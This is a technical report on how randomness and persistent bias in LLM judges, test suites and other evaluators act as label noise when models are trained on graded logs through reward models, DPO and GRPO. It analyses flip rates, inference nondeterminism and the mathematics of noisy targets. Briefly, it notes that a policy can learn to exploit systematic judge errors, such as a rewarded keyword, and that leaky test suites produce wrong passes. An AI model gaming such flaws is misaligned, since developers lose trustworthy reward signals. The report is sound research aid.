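# Evaluator randomness as label noise when models learn from graded logs

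## Graded logs and the noise in their scores

A graded log is a stored set of inputs, language models' outputs for those inputs, and an evaluator's scores for the outputs. The evaluator can be a person, a suite of software tests, a measurement of how fast a program runs, or a second language model instructed to grade, called a judge. Developers train new models on these logs, largely because machine grading is much cheaper than human grading. But many evaluators are partly random. A judge may give an answer 7 out of 10, then give the same text 6 on a second reading. The log usually keeps one of these scores, and a model trained on the log uses it as a target. Such errors in training targets are called label noise.

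Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a widely used log. They collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one, which produced 255,864 outputs. GPT-4 then scored every output from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique of it. Cui and colleagues knew that GPT-4's scoring was partly random. One precaution they took was to put all four answers to an instruction into a single prompt, so that GPT-4 would at least score them by the same standard.

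### What developers do with the logs

The most direct way to use graded logs is to fit a value estimate, which predicts the score an output will receive. Developers call it a reward model when it replaces the evaluator in later training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which learns from comparisons between outputs. The model assigns each output a reward, and the probability that one output beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded preferences most probable.

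Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given input. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of outputs, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", and raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. Developers use different rules to turn scores into pairs. In the version of UltraFeedback used to train the chat model Zephyr, the top-scoring output is chosen and the rejected output is picked at random from the other three, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter rule for its helpfulness data. A judge scores several candidates from 1 to 10, and the developers pair the best with the worst, keeping the pair only if the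 best scored above 6 and the gap is at least 2. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, also found that high contrast within pairs was critical to gains from DPO. The model's developers mixed GPT-judged pairs with pairs that needed no judge, because a larger model's output was treated as better than a smaller one's.

An even simpler use of graded logs is to choose outputs for a model to imitate. *From SFT to RL* (2026) studies models that look for security flaws in code. A teacher model wrote eight candidate analyses per query, and a judge checked each against the known facts of the flaw. The study dropped queries with no correct candidate. In such a scheme, the model is trained to imitate any analysis the judge wrongly passes, whereas a wrongly failed analysis is only left out of the training data.

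Finally, a log can help estimate how another policy would have scored on the same inputs. One method reweights the logged scores, multiplying each by the ratio of the new policy's probability for that output to the old policy's. Another, the direct method, averages a value estimate's predictions over the outputs that the new policy would produce. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested these methods on 4,961 prompts and five policies. A standard reweighting estimator ordered pairs of policies correctly only 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Generating new outputs and scoring them with a calibrated judge achieved 94%. They attribute the reweighting result to poor coverage, because a response is a long string of words and the old policy hardly ever writes the responses typical of the new one. So for long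 free text, poor coverage is probably a bigger obstacle to this use of a log than noise in the scores. Landesberg and Narayan think reweighting may still work for short outputs or nearly identical policies. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) also starts from stored outputs and judged scores, but supplements observational logs with randomised data.

### Three parts of a recorded score

Each number in the log is a sum:

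recorded score = quality + persistent error + scoring noise

Quality is what the developers want the score to measure. An output's expected score is the average score it would get if the same evaluator graded it infinitely many times. Persistent error is the expected score minus quality, and scoring noise is the recorded score minus the expected score. Scoring noise therefore averages zero, and averaging repeated gradings by the same evaluator reduces it but does not change persistent error.

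Classical test theory, the statistics behind educational testing, has a similar equation. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab on measuring AI systems, writes an observed score as a true score plus an error, and defines the true score as the expectation of the observed one. The word "true" is misleading, because a true score in this sense can be wrong. In the chapter's example, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is perfectly consistent, but all its true scores are two degrees too high. The theory's measure of consistency is called reliability. For a log, it is the share of the variance in recorded scores that comes from differences in expected score between outputs.

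Persistent error can easily be the larger problem. A judge may favour long answers, or whichever answer it reads first, on every rerun. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that the spread between three judges' scores on the same outputs was two to four times the spread of one judge's scores over ten reruns. The judges cannot all be right, so at least some of them carry persistent error. Comparing judges will not expose all of it, however. *CyclicJudge* (2026) models each score with a fixed offset for each judge plus a random residual, and measures the offsets from the panel's average, so they do not include any bias that the whole panel shares.

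A test suite that always gives the same output the same verdict has no scoring noise, but its verdicts can still be wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) mention a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies such persistent wrong passes, task by task, in a deployed suite of code tests.

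Pass/fail scores obey the same equation, but random errors in the verdicts produce some persistent error as well as scoring noise, because they bring the expected scores of good and bad outputs closer together. If an evaluator passes 20% of bad outputs (its false-positive rate) and fails 20% of good ones (its false-negative rate), at random on each grading, then a good output with quality 1 has an expected score of 0.8, and a bad output with quality 0 has an expected score of 0.2. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, which is called Youden's index, or J. Here J is 0.6. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information about quality.

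The word "random" has a second meaning in this literature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, given the correct verdict, it is independent of the input and the output, and systematic if it depends on them, for instance on whether the output contains a certain keyword. This distinction matters for training because a policy can learn to write the keyword. It differs from the distinction between scoring noise and persistent error. For example, typing mistakes scattered through an answer key have no pattern for a policy to exploit, but every regrading repeats them.

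A deterministic judge doesn't solve the problem either. Developers can usually get the same score each time by fixing the random seed or setting the judge's temperature (the parameter that controls how randomly it picks words) to zero. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call the result "fixed randomness", because the repeated score is still a single draw from the distribution of scores the judge could have given. In this report's terms, fixing the seed turns scoring noise into persistent error, which regrading can't reveal.

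### Two responses, each graded once

Suppose that a judge's expected score is 7.0 for response A and 6.5 for response B, and that a single grading has a standard deviation of 1.0. That standard deviation is a round number chosen for illustration, and measured values vary. Real gaps between responses can be smaller than half a point. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI judges score pairs of well-matched answers fifty times each on a ten-point scale. The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

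Grade A and B once each. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the difference between the recorded scores has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. B comes out ahead whenever the noise favours it by more than half a point, which is 0.35 of that standard deviation. For normally distributed noise the probability is

P(B outscores A) = Φ(−0.5 / √2) ≈ 0.36,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a log of 10,000 such pairs, about 3,600 would carry the wrong label, with B marked as the better response.

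The figure moves somewhat with the details of grading:

- If the judge gives only whole numbers, about 26% of the pairs tie and B wins outright in about 24%. Breaking the ties by coin toss brings the share of wrong labels back to 37%.
- If the judge scores both responses in one prompt, as in UltraFeedback, part of the error may be common to both and cancel. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the share of wrong labels falls to 31%.
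- A minimum gap of 2 points, as in the LLM-jp-4 rule, would keep only about 18% of the pairs. Some 21% of those kept would still be the wrong way round.

In these calculations, a label is wrong if it contradicts the ranking given by the judge's own expected scores. If the judge overrates A by one point because A is longer, then A's true quality is 6.0, B is the better response, and the 36% of labels that favour B are correct.

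The harm from noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 also depends on how much the expected scores vary across the log. If half the outputs resembled A and half resembled B, the expected scores would have a variance of 0.0625 against a noise variance of 1, and reliability would be about 6%. If the expected scores had a variance of 4, the same judge's reliability would be 80%.

### Frozen and redrawn noise

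Frozen noise stays the same once a score is logged. Training usually makes several passes over the data, and each pass uses the same score. If the log has 6.2 for output A and 7.1 for output B, a DPO run of three passes pushes the policy towards B three times. Redrawn noise is new each time the evaluator grades an output. If the evaluator regraded this pair before every pass, A would win about two of the three comparisons on average.

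The noise in a log is normally frozen because nobody regrades the outputs. Regrading takes another call to the judge for every output, and people keep logs largely to avoid those calls. Melikidze and colleagues observe that standard methods of learning from preferences treat the dataset as fixed. The errors on different entries can still offset one another. Across many pairs like A and B, the better response wins 64 times out of 100, so a model that learns only the overall pattern will favour the better response, but a model that memorises individual entries will also memorise the 36 wrong results.

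*DeepSeekMath* (2024) distinguishes offline sampling, in which the training outputs come from the initial model, from online sampling, in which they come from the current policy. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) notes that, unlike in ordinary supervised classification, the policy being trained generates its own training data. Online outputs are new and have no stored scores, so the evaluator has to grade them during training. *Grad2Reward* (2026) writes the reward as a random draw from the judge's probabilities for "true" and "false". In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye deliberately added errors to test results and redrew the errors each time a prompt recurred. They point out that such experiments do not model an evaluator's persistent blind spots.

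Grading online does not guarantee that the noise is redrawn, though. The online reward often comes from a reward model that developers fitted earlier to a log. If the model learned frozen noise from that log, it repeats the same error at every grading. An incorrect reference answer also causes persistent error, because it leads to new outputs being misgraded in the same way on every pass.

Many experiments with online training use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each input, the policy generates a group of outputs, and the evaluator scores them all. Each output's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, while a clipping rule and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep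 the changes small. If two outputs in a group of eight pass a test and six fail, the passes have an advantage of about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. The group mean replaces the separate value model that older methods train. Because an advantage depends entirely on the rest of the group, developers often run GRPO with far more samples per input than those methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Gupta and Joshi list two common variants: Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO, which discards groups whose outputs all have the same reward, since the policy can't learn from them. In the original *DeepSeekMath* run, the policy generated 64 outputs per question and was updated once after each round of sampling, so a noisy score affected only one training step.

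## How much scores change when the same output is graded again

### Why a judge's score changes

The studies in this section all concern judges, though test results and timings can also vary between gradings. A judge writes its verdict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a score, one different word early on can lead to a different argument and a different score. Setting the temperature to zero removes this source of noise because the software then always picks the most probable token.

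Scores can still vary at temperature zero. Horace He explained the main reason in September 2025, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In the article's example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while subtracting first gives 0.1. If the order stays the same, the result does too, and He showed that a graphics processor can repeat a matrix multiplication a thousand times without any difference. But servers process many users' requests in batches, and the software divides up its sums differently depending on the batch size, so a busy server does slightly different arithmetic on a request than a quiet one. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives a code example in which the batch size determines how many pieces one calculation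 is split into. Some models also send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, and other people's requests can affect which ones, according to *DiFR* (2025).

These differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. He sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of the 1,000 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". He then switched to "batch-invariant" routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. These routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for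 running models, later cut the slowdown from about 62% to 34%. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed does not prevent the variation, because the seed controls only the sampling.

Providers can also change a model, or the system that runs it, without changing its name. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) found that providers can redirect or retire model names that carry no date. Dated names are safer but don't guarantee identical behavior. The paper cites Anthropic's documentation, which says that a model identifier fixes the model's weights, but that changes in the serving infrastructure can still cause "minor differences in observable behavior". Some providers return a "fingerprint" with each reply to identify the system behind it, but the fingerprints did not predict stability. OpenAI returned 19 different fingerprints in one day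 of testing, and replies with the same fingerprint agreed slightly less often (85%) than replies with different ones (88%). DeepSeek's replies changed even though its fingerprint stayed the same.

Unlike sampling or server load, a change to the evaluator model can shift the expected scores. A log graded over several months may therefore contain scores from what are in effect two evaluators. In that case, regrading the old outputs today would not show how noisy the original grading was.

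### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one when a judge grades the same output, or the same pair of outputs, many times. If a judge prefers A in 40 of 50 trials and B in the other 10, the flip rate is 20%. The chance that two separate gradings disagree is higher, at 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by chance:

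α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.8 is the threshold for good agreement. Because alpha corrects for chance, the same raw agreement can produce very different values. Suppose two runs of a pass/fail judge agree on 90% of outputs. If each run passes half the outputs, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and alpha is 0.8. If each run passes 95% of them, chance would produce 90.5% agreement, and alpha is slightly below zero. For scores on an ordered scale, researchers usually count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5.

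For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation to estimate reliability from repeated gradings. Like reliability, it is lower for a set of similar outputs than for a varied one.

### How often verdicts change

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each on three benchmarks, with the same prompts and settings every time, including a temperature of 0.6. On SummaC, the judges labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the source article. On MT-Bench, they chose the better of two chatbots' conversations or declared a tie. The accuracy figures below are for SummaC and compare the judges' labels with human ones. They are "balanced", meaning that the two kinds of summary count equally.

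| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, single run (mean ± standard deviation) | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% ± 2.06 | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled into Qwen) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% ± 0.50 | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% ± 0.32 | 80.6% | 79.2% |

None of the judges reached an alpha of 0.8 on either benchmark. If a judge used both SummaC labels equally often, an alpha of 0.33 would mean that two runs disagreed on about a third of the summaries, and an alpha of 0.79 would mean they disagreed on about one in nine. On MT-Bench, even Qwen, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried adding examples to the SummaC prompt and asking for step-by-step reasoning, but neither made the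 judges more consistent.

In the third benchmark, SummEval, graders score four aspects of a summary from 1 to 5. DeepSeek and Qwen were quite consistent on coherence and factual consistency, but very inconsistent on fluency. This may be because most of the summaries were fluent. If nearly every summary deserves the same score, chance agreement is high, so a few changed scores are enough to lower alpha.

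Some items are much less stable than others. In Yagubyan's study of well-matched answers, described earlier, two judges repeated each of 29 comparisons fifty times. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the medians were only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. Eight questions had flip rates above 20% with GPT-4o-mini, and another eight never flipped. The highest flip rate, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning task, was 56%. A flip rate can exceed 50% here because a tie counts as a third outcome. Coding, writing and reasoning questions tended to be less stable than knowledge questions, although there were too few in each category to be sure.

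Yagubyan's separate averages for the stable and unstable questions suggest that closer to one verdict in five would change on a second grading. Yagubyan infers about one in seven from the mean flip rate, but this estimate is too low because the flip rate understates how often two single verdicts disagree.

Yagubyan also calculated how many votes it takes to get a stable verdict. A single grading matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Three votes raised this to about 90%, and 11 votes to 95%. For the 15 less stable questions, it took 15 votes to reach 90%. These figures measure only repeatability, because they compare verdicts with the judge's own majority, which could still be wrong.

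These flip rates are probably higher than in most logs. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and describes the experiment as a stress test. A log that pairs strong outputs with weak ones should have fewer flips. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the two answers in each trial, so some flips may come from a preference for one position. With GPT-4o-mini, the answer shown first won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions.

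Zhu and Zhang's first experiment is a more extreme case of close outputs. A judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct, having seen some or all of the working. When Zhu and Zhang repeated the measurements, the estimates changed by a median of less than 0.007, but the median correlation between the original and repeated rankings of the four solutions was only 0.40. For about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so there was often little to rank. In the typical group, the two closest estimates differed by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, far less than the noise. So a log of rankings or preferences can be very noisy even when the scores behind it are nearly constant.

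### How much numerical scores change

In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five commercial models grade a company chatbot's answers to real users' questions, ten times each. The models scored every answer from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness. Completeness scores generally varied the most. The prompt asked only whether the answer was "a complete response", which leaves a model largely free to decide what a complete response should contain.

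Scoring noise sometimes consists of large jumps rather than small movements around an average. At temperature 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave most answers the same accuracy score nearly every time, but it gave a few answers 1 on some runs and 0 on others. Lau's prompt may have contributed to this, because it told the judges to give 0 on all criteria to any answer that amounted to "I don't know". The score could therefore jump from one end of the scale to the other depending on whether the judge applied that rule. If such an answer has an expected score of 0.6, the log will still record either 0 or 1.

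Lau found another source of error in the software that reads the scores. The judges sometimes did not follow the required format, and the software then recorded a wrong or invalid score even when the judge's assessment had not changed.

Yagubyan's repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 on a ten-point scale, compared with the 1.0 assumed in the example of responses A and B. Using 0.60 in that example, where A and B were half a point apart, lowers the share of wrong labels from 36% to about 28%. At the smaller average gaps in Yagubyan's experiment, 0.19 and 0.36 points, about 41% and 34% of labels would be wrong. These figures are rough because they assume normally distributed noise of the same size for both judges, and scores close to the top of the scale cannot be exactly normal.

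The intraclass correlations were 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so noise accounted for 42% and 23% of the variance in their scores. These shares depend on which answers were graded, and nearly all of these answers were good, so their expected scores varied little. In a log whose expected scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, noise with a standard deviation of 0.60 points would leave a reliability of about 92%.

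### What deterministic settings achieve

Setting the temperature to zero usually makes scores more repeatable, but the effect varies by model. In Lau's experiment, it removed nearly all the variation from Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and clearly reduced it for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Haiku's completeness scores became more variable. Average scores were about the same at both temperatures, which suggests that the setting mostly affected scoring noise rather than expected scores.

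Yagubyan found a similar difference between models. At temperature zero, the mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the servers, but the order of the answers could be responsible for some of them. A deterministic judge that always chose the first answer would flip its verdict about half the time if the order was random. One question had a flip rate of 50% at temperature zero.

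More repeatable scores are not necessarily more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned sampling off, accuracy on SummaC fell by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points for the three judges. They conclude that turning it off hurts performance, but none of these drops is larger than one standard deviation of the single-run results, so it seems safer to say that accuracy did not improve. Taking the majority verdict of three sampled runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. A likely explanation is that voting moves the label towards the verdict the judge usually reaches with sampling on, while a judge without sampling repeats a single verdict even when it is not the usual one.

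Exact repeatability is also hard to get from a commercial service. In Zhu and Zhang's second experiment, a Qwen model on a shared server ranked ten candidate solutions in each of 100 requests. At least 24 hours later, they sent exactly the same requests again, identical to the byte. Only 78 of the 100 rankings matched, although Zhu and Zhang had decided in advance that 99 would have to. The number of mismatches depends heavily on what counts as one:

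- All ten candidates were in the same order in 78% of the rankings.
- The same candidate came first in 95%.
- Any two candidates were in the same order 98.6% of the time.

Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent candidates. The 95% figure is the relevant one for a log that keeps only the best candidate, and the 98.6% figure is probably the relevant one for a log of preference pairs.

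Further tests made it unlikely that a silent overnight update caused the disagreement. Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. Median agreement on the full ranking was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days. A second round over five days gave almost the same result. Rankings also varied across repeated requests at four providers, where median agreement within a day ranged from 74% for Mistral to 88% for DeepSeek.

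Zhu and Zhang then ran an open-weight judge on their own server with batch-invariant routines. Excluding malformed replies, the rankings agreed 98.7% of the time when the server handled one request at a time. With eight other streams of requests running, agreement fell to 89.3%, close to that of the best commercial service. In theory, the routines should have produced identical rankings in both conditions, as they did in He's test with the Feynman prompt. Zhu and Zhang do not identify why the rankings varied. They tested only one model with one version of the serving software, so the problem may be specific to that setup. Developers who need exact repeatability should probably test for it under a realistic load instead of relying on the routines.

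### Averages, disagreements between judges and persistent error

Scoring noise hardly matters when the goal is to estimate an average over many outputs. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiment, many of Qwen's individual labels changed between runs, but its overall accuracy varied by only about a third of a percentage point. *MÖVE*, the German benchmark, reports a similar result from having GPT-4o mini grade 200 outputs per task ten times. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeated scores for one output had an average standard deviation of about 0.05, while the 95% confidence intervals for the mean score over all the outputs were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. Independent errors would produce roughly this result, since 0.05 divided by the square root of 200 is 0.0035, which gives an interval about 0.014 wide.

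So someone comparing the average scores of two policies can often ignore the noise, unless the policies are very close. *MÖVE* notes that its intervals were about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in its ranking. Training on a log is different because it uses the individual scores.

The *MÖVE* results also suggest that the choice of judge can matter more than scoring noise. The standard deviation between three judges' scores for the same output was between 0.10 and 0.22, depending on the metric. This is two to four times the standard deviation within one judge, or about 5 to 17 times in terms of variance. However, the developers measured the variation within a judge at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and judges at ordinary settings are usually noisier. In Yagubyan's experiment, flip rates at temperature 1 were roughly two to five times those at temperature zero. Repeated grading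 could therefore help more, relative to changing the judge, than the *MÖVE* ratio implies, at least for logs whose judges sampled their scores.

Most of the disagreement between the *MÖVE* judges looks systematic. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score for faithfulness to the source on 90% of outputs. When the developers read the cases with the most disagreement, they found that GPT-4o mini marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source explicitly stated the causal link, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences.

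Repeated grading cannot detect errors that a judge repeats each time, even severe ones. Zhu and Zhang showed this by planting known mistakes in solutions to arithmetic problems and having a judge rank them alongside the correct solution in four passes. Only 19 of 765 comparisons between a correct and an incorrect solution changed across the passes, and the judge was usually right. But when the mistake was an off-by-one slip that changed the answer by at least 100%, the judge ranked the correct solution higher in only a third of 36 judgments, which is worse than guessing.

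Persistent error can also come from the wording of the prompt. Yagubyan wrote two prompts with the same meaning and ran each twenty times per question. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these were close questions, where even a majority of twenty can change by chance, but repeating only one of the prompts could not have revealed any effect of wording.

Lau argues that a judge that is always wrong in the same way is still usable, because people can learn to disregard it. They can only do this after discovering the error, which requires comparing the judge's scores with something else. Human labels are the usual choice, but they are noisy too. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's MT-Bench data, different people's verdicts agreed with an alpha of only 0.48. The benchmarks contain no repeated gradings by the same person, so we cannot tell how much of that disagreement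 is scoring noise and how much comes from lasting differences in preference.

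## Mathematical analysis of noise in fitted value estimates

### Why noise can be harmless

There is a good mathematical case that scoring noise only increases the amount of data a value estimate needs. Suppose a model learns to predict scores by minimising squared error. Let s be an output's recorded score, q its expected score and σ² the variance of the scoring noise. (Despite the letter, q is not quality, because it includes any persistent error.) If the model predicts v, its average loss over all the scores the evaluator might have recorded is

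E[(v − s)²] = (v − q)² + σ²

The cross term is zero because the noise averages to zero. σ² does not depend on the prediction v, so the best prediction is still the expected score q. If the expected score is 7 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, predicting 7 gives an average squared error of 1 and predicting 6 gives 2. The noise adds 1 to both losses, which would otherwise be 0 and 1. The best prediction is the same even if the noise is not normally distributed or is larger for some outputs than others.

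Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018), in *Noise2Noise*, tested this argument on photographs. They trained one network to turn noisy images into clean ones, and another to turn noisy images into different noisy versions of them. The second network cannot predict the new noise, so training with squared error moves its output towards the average of the possible targets, which is the clean image. The two networks scored 31.63 and 31.61 decibels on a measure of closeness to the clean image, and learned equally fast. However, the supply of noisy examples was unlimited, so the result applies to redrawn noise.

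The argument depends on the loss function. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for pass/fail scores, is also minimized at the expected score, but absolute error is minimized at the median. If a judge scores an answer 1 on 60% of gradings and 0 on the rest, like the unstable answers in Lau's experiment, minimizing squared error gives a prediction of 0.6, while minimizing absolute error gives 1.

Transforming the scores can also move the minimum. Tinits and Mann (2025), in *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training*, derive the value a model learns under several losses. Applied to a program that takes 4 seconds on half its runs and 9 seconds on the other half, their formulas give:

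| Loss | Learned running time |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 6.5 seconds (the mean) |
| Squared error between logarithms | 6.0 seconds |
| Squared error divided by the square of the recorded time | 4.8 seconds |
| Squared error divided by the square of the prediction | 7.5 seconds |

More data does not correct the last three values. Developers still have a reason to use such losses, because a few extreme measurements can dominate ordinary squared error. Tinits and Mann show that some combinations of loss and transformation limit the effect of outliers while adding little bias.

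### How much data the noise costs

A linear model shows the size of the cost. Suppose it predicts scores from d features of each output and learns from n graded outputs. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give the exact expected squared error for new outputs when the features are normally distributed and the expected score really is a linear function of them:

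error = σ²d / (n − d − 1)

Each fitted coefficient is a weighted sum of the recorded scores, so it contains some of their noise. The resulting error in the fitted values grows with the number of coefficients and shrinks with the number of graded outputs. With 100 features and noise of one point per score, the typical error is about 1 point after 200 graded outputs, 0.33 points after 1,000 and 0.10 points after 10,000. A log with tens of thousands of entries can therefore support a good value estimate even if its individual scores are noisy. Sudjianto and Burakov found larger errors in simulations where the features had more extreme values, so these figures are somewhat optimistic for small logs.

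The formula also shows how to allocate a fixed number of gradings. Grading every output twice halves σ², while grading twice as many outputs once replaces n with 2n. The second option is always better in this model, though the difference is small when n is much larger than d. Lehtinen and colleagues found the same pattern in their photographs. Given 2,000 noisy exposures, they got better results from 1,000 images with two exposures each than from 100 images with twenty each. Preferring new outputs assumes that producing and grading one takes no more resources than grading an existing output again, which will often be false if a large model has to write the output.

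Persistent error adds a term that more data does not reduce. If B is the average squared persistent error, and the features can express that error, the total becomes B + σ²d/(n − d − 1). A consistent but biased evaluator may be the better choice for a small log. Suppose a judge has a noise variance of 1 and a B of 0.1, while a human grader has a noise variance of 2 and no persistent error. With 100 features, the judge's scores give the better value estimate up to about 1,100 outputs, after which the human's scores do.

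Sudjianto and Burakov found a similar limit while predicting whether customers would get money back in 231,521 credit card complaints. A model trained on another model's probabilities had the same decision cost as its teacher. A model trained on the actual outcomes, which are much noisier targets than probabilities, had an 8% lower decision cost.

### Frozen noise and repeated passes

Making more passes over a log does not average out frozen noise. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, analyse a linear model that learns by gradient descent from N examples over K passes. At first, each extra pass is worth almost as much as a pass over new data, because the model has not yet learned everything the examples can teach it. Once K is much larger than the logarithm of N, the error settles at

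σ²d / (2N)

regardless of the number of passes. (The 2 appears because they define the loss as half the squared error.) If an evaluator regraded every output before each pass, a least-squares fit to all the scores would instead have an error of about σ²d/(2NK). So ten passes with redrawn noise could reduce the noise variance to a tenth, but ten passes with frozen noise could not.

A linear model with few features cannot memorise individual scores. It comes closer to doing so as d approaches n, and the error given by the formula above grows without limit. Large neural networks have enough parameters to fit every score exactly, which statisticians call interpolation. This is not always harmful. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues studied "double descent" in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). In double descent, the error on new data peaks when the model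 has barely enough parameters to fit its training data, then falls again as the model grows.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) explains this by separating the noise a model stores from the noise that affects its predictions for new inputs. Every interpolating model stores all the label noise in its training data. The paper compares these models to students who have memorised an answer key containing typing errors. One student answers new questions from an understanding of the topic, so the errors do no harm. Another copies the answer to the most similar question, including any error. A value estimate that gives each new output the score of its nearest neighbour in the log is like the second student, and it has all the noise of a single grading no matter how large the log is.

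It would be risky to assume that a particular model behaves like the first student. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) analyses a method that predicts each label from a weighted average of the training labels. One parameter controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. At only one value does the noise become harmless as the amount of data grows. At higher values, the share of wrong labels limits the error. At lower values, even a small share of wrong labels can cause a large error.

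Stopping training early may prevent the memorisation, because networks often learn general patterns before exceptions. In experiments with small networks, *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) found that ordinary gradient descent took a median of 18 passes to fit clean labels completely, but 113 to 122 when some labels were wrong. However, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks learning arithmetic memorised the noisy labels faster than the clean ones in the early passes. Those networks used the whole dataset for every update. Language models usually don't, so the first result is probably the better guide to their behaviour.

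Reward models are especially sensitive to repeated passes because they usually learn from comparisons. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) observe that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons can get worse after a single pass. They explain this with an example of three outputs whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The log compares the first output with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The first output has a 73% chance of winning that comparison. Whichever output wins, widening the fitted reward gap in its favor always lowers the loss, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. In 27% of such logs, the third output wins, and the best fit rates it infinitely higher than the first. Real training stops at a finite gap, but every pass widens it.

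Assuming one comparison per pair is realistic, since most logs record only one result. However, the example gives each output a separate reward, whereas a neural reward model uses the same parameters for all outputs, so thousands of similar pairs can counteract one wrong result.

### Noise that depends on the output

Noise can also change the expected score, for example at the ends of a bounded scale. Suppose a judge's assessment of an answer is normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, but the highest score it can give is 10. Half the assessments would be above 10 and are recorded as 10, so the average recorded score is 9.60. An answer assessed at 9 on average gets an average recorded score of 8.92, and one assessed at 7 is almost unaffected. The gap between the best two answers shrinks from 1 point to 0.68. Lehtinen and colleagues mention the same problem in photographs,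 where the brightest pixels cannot get any brighter.

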